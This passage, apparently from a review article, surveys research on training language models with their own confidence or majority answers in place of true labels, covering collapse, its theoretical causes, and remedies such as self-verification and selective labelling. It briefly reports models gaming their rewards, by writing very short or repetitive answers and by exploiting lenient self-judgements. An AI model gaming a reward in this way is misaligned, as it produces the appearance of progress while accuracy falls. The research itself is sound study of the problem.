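The theory also shows that such training becomes impractical when even the most probable response has a low probability. A learner that only draws samples must draw a response before it can reinforce it. If the most probable response to a question has a probability of one in a thousand, the learner will typically need about a thousand samples to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that for some classes of models, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable response. Exploring responses deliberately can reduce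 the number of samples needed if the models have enough structure to exploit.

These theorems are about finding the response to which the model gives the highest probability, which isn't necessarily the right one. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable. This was often more accurate than picking the most probable token at each step. Training on responses selected this way also helped in the cases they tried. The models' probabilities therefore tended to favour right answers on those tasks, but the theorems don't guarantee this for other tasks.

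### What happens when training continues

To see how long the benefit lasts, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with the majority reward and once with the correct answers. They tested both versions on other competition problems. At first the version trained with the majority reward did as well as the other, or slightly better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it increasingly gave the same wrong answer across its attempts at a problem.

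The experiments tested five confidence rewards and varied four training settings, including the number of answers per question. Performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. One used the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two rewards that average over the tokens, as RENT's does, led the model to repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Accuracy declined more slowly with the majority reward and a reward called self-certainty.

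Training a model to be more confident on a single question can raise its accuracy at first and then lower it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained models to lower the entropy of their answers to one question. After ten steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 had risen from 53.0% to 78.8%. Its average score on mathematics tests peaked at about ten steps and then declined, although entropy kept falling. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved, from an average of 23.6% to 24.3%, and a model already trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers dropped from 44.1% to 39.1%.

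Gao and colleagues found that with the same settings, one random seed could give an average score twice as high as another. Although the training itself needed no label, they used correct answers to choose the training question, because they wanted one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

An agent would also have trouble knowing when to stop training, because its reward keeps rising during the collapse. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training with correct answers, and they found a strong correlation between the two across seven models. They say this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that correct answers would give, which an agent without those answers couldn't measure directly.

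### Why training on wrong answers can correct others

Average scores don't show whether training corrects mistakes or only makes the model more consistent. To find out, He and colleagues used an entropy reward to train a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems from MATH500. They checked whether the model's answer was right when it always picked the most probable next token. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The other 22 stayed the same, and the model became more confident in them.

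In the two corrected cases, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually right when the model's ordinary answer was wrong. This fits the theory of Huang and colleagues, in which picking one token at a time can miss a response that the model scores higher as a whole. Training led the model to give an answer that its own score already ranked above its ordinary one.

He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training kept reinforcing wrong answers to these problems, but the copies came to answer two other problems correctly.

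Training on a wrong answer to one problem can make a model more accurate on others, because it changes parameters that the model uses for all of them. The model becomes more decisive on the other problems too, which helps where its confidence already leans toward the right answer. The two test problems were favourable cases, since they were the two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The experiment therefore shows that this transfer can happen, but not how often.

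In a larger test with a similar result, He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and trained the model on those with the majority reward. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model's scores on AIME and AMC problems had improved. Some of this gain may have nothing to do with confidence. Prabhudesai et al. found that a random reward also raised another Qwen model's scores on both competitions, about as much as a reward for format did.

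### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable when training goes beyond what the model already knows, but it didn't happen in some of their own experiments. When they trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable, whereas sets of 512 or more led to collapse. When they trained on the 40 problems of one AMC test, scores rose and then held steady. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Small training sets may be one reason RENT's results looked so good, since four of its five sets had 500 problems or fewer.

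The starting model matters too. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80% of rewards stayed accurate throughout. For the ordinary Qwen model of the same size, the figure fell to almost zero by step 200. An ordinary Llama model collapsed by step 40.

The theory of sharpening treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why the number of problems should matter. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In his simplified model, every problem is a yes-no question with one parameter of its own, and a shared parameter moves all the answers toward yes or all toward no. If the majority reward uses three samples per question and the probability of yes is p, the average push toward yes is proportional to

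p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose a model assigns a 0.60 probability to yes on half the questions and a 0.60 probability to no on the other half. The two groups' pushes on the shared parameter cancel. If chance then moves every answer slightly toward yes, the probability of yes might rise to 0.65 in the first group, while the probability of no falls to 0.55 in the second. The first group now pushes toward yes with a strength of 0.068, and the second pushes toward no with a strength of 0.025. The shared parameter therefore moves further toward yes, and the imbalance grows.

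If both groups start at 0.90 instead, the same kind of accident might leave them at 0.92 and 0.88. The pushes are then 0.062 toward yes and 0.080 toward no, so the imbalance shrinks. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 0.79, and imbalances grow below that level and shrink above it.

Whether the model collapses depends on a race. As each question sharpens on its own, it moves toward the safe range above 0.79. But with N questions, each question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter gets a contribution from every question. The more questions there are, the longer they stay undecided and the more time a shared bias has to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of questions as

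N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F))

Here δ is the size of the initial accidental bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F is the push at the starting confidence, and F* is the largest possible push. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 0.62, the critical number was about 536. Below that number, the model kept the 80% of majority answers that were right at the start, but above it, the model gave every question the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. Models with a starting confidence above 0.79 never collapsed, even with ten times as much training.

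This contradicts the claim that collapse is inevitable, but only for the simplified model. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. When he built the network so that no parameter could push all its answers the same way, it never collapsed, but it did collapse when he added such a parameter back. One ordinary network that started with almost no undecided questions still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Predictions based on each network's untrained state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. He tested no pretrained language models.

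Ding also tried a remedy, rewarding the network for balancing its yes and no answers across questions. This preserved accuracy in the simplified model. In the Transformer, it stopped the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on some other pattern unrelated to the task.

Training can also avoid collapse without correcting errors. In the simplified model, the confident versions that stayed stable kept the same top answer to every question, so they corrected no errors and added none.

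### Rewarding a check instead of confidence

A model might do better if its reward depended on a check that is easier than answering. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a combination is easier than searching for one because it takes only a little arithmetic. In their self-verification method, the model writes a solution and then judges whether it is correct.

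Rewarding the model using its own checks of its solutions raised accuracy on new puzzles much more than an entropy reward did. About 200 steps into training, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own lenient judgements, but the rewards then recovered while the solutions kept improving. Accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80% for a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions. The base version succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

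He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model itself makes the judgement. The judgement is not new evidence, but unlike an entropy reward, it involves further computation relevant to the answer. The test covered one kind of puzzle and two small model sizes, so it is only an early sign that such training can avoid collapse.

### Buying a few true labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with the majority reward but left out every question on which the majority answer was wrong. The models stayed stable, so wrong majority answers seem to cause the collapse, even though a small set of them did no harm in the test with 32 problems. An agent can't apply this remedy by itself, because it needs the correct answers to know which questions to leave out.

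A cheaper remedy is to get correct answers, or true labels, for only some of the questions, and some labels help more than others. Suppose five of a model's eight answers to a question agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the majority reward trains the model toward the wrong answer and away from the right one, and a true label exactly reverses both adjustments. If the other three are also wrong, a true label gives all eight answers a reward of zero. The training method compares answers to the same question with one another, so it makes no adjustment, and the label stops the model from being trained toward the wrong answer without teaching it the right one. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value by the distance between the adjustments made with the majority reward and those made with the true label. By this measure, the first label is worth twice as much as the second.

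An agent has to estimate this value before it sees the label. The CARE method uses two small classifiers whose inputs are the model's activations, the lengths of its answers and how much the answers agree. The first predicts whether the majority answer to a question is right, and CARE keeps the questions whose majority answers seem most reliable. The second estimates how misleading the majority answer is on each remaining question. CARE gets labels for the questions with the highest estimates and discards the rest.

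The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. In both rows with 20% true labels, the model also trained on majority answers.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
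| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because the model still trained on the wrong majority answers to the others. When CARE chose which questions to label, the largest model came within one point of its score with full labelling. The scores from training on majority answers alone look good for a method that collapses, probably because Wang and colleagues aim for the best version of the model from any point in training. Identifying that version also requires correct answers.

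Much of CARE's advantage comes from leaving doubtful questions out of training. Wang and colleagues also tried using full knowledge of the correct answers to choose the 20% of questions to label, while keeping the majority answers for the rest. The 4-billion-parameter model then reached 35.0%, less than with CARE. Random labelling also worked better when the model trained only on the labelled questions. An agent with no labels could also try to discard doubtful questions, but CARE's classifiers learn which questions are doubtful from the labels it has already obtained.
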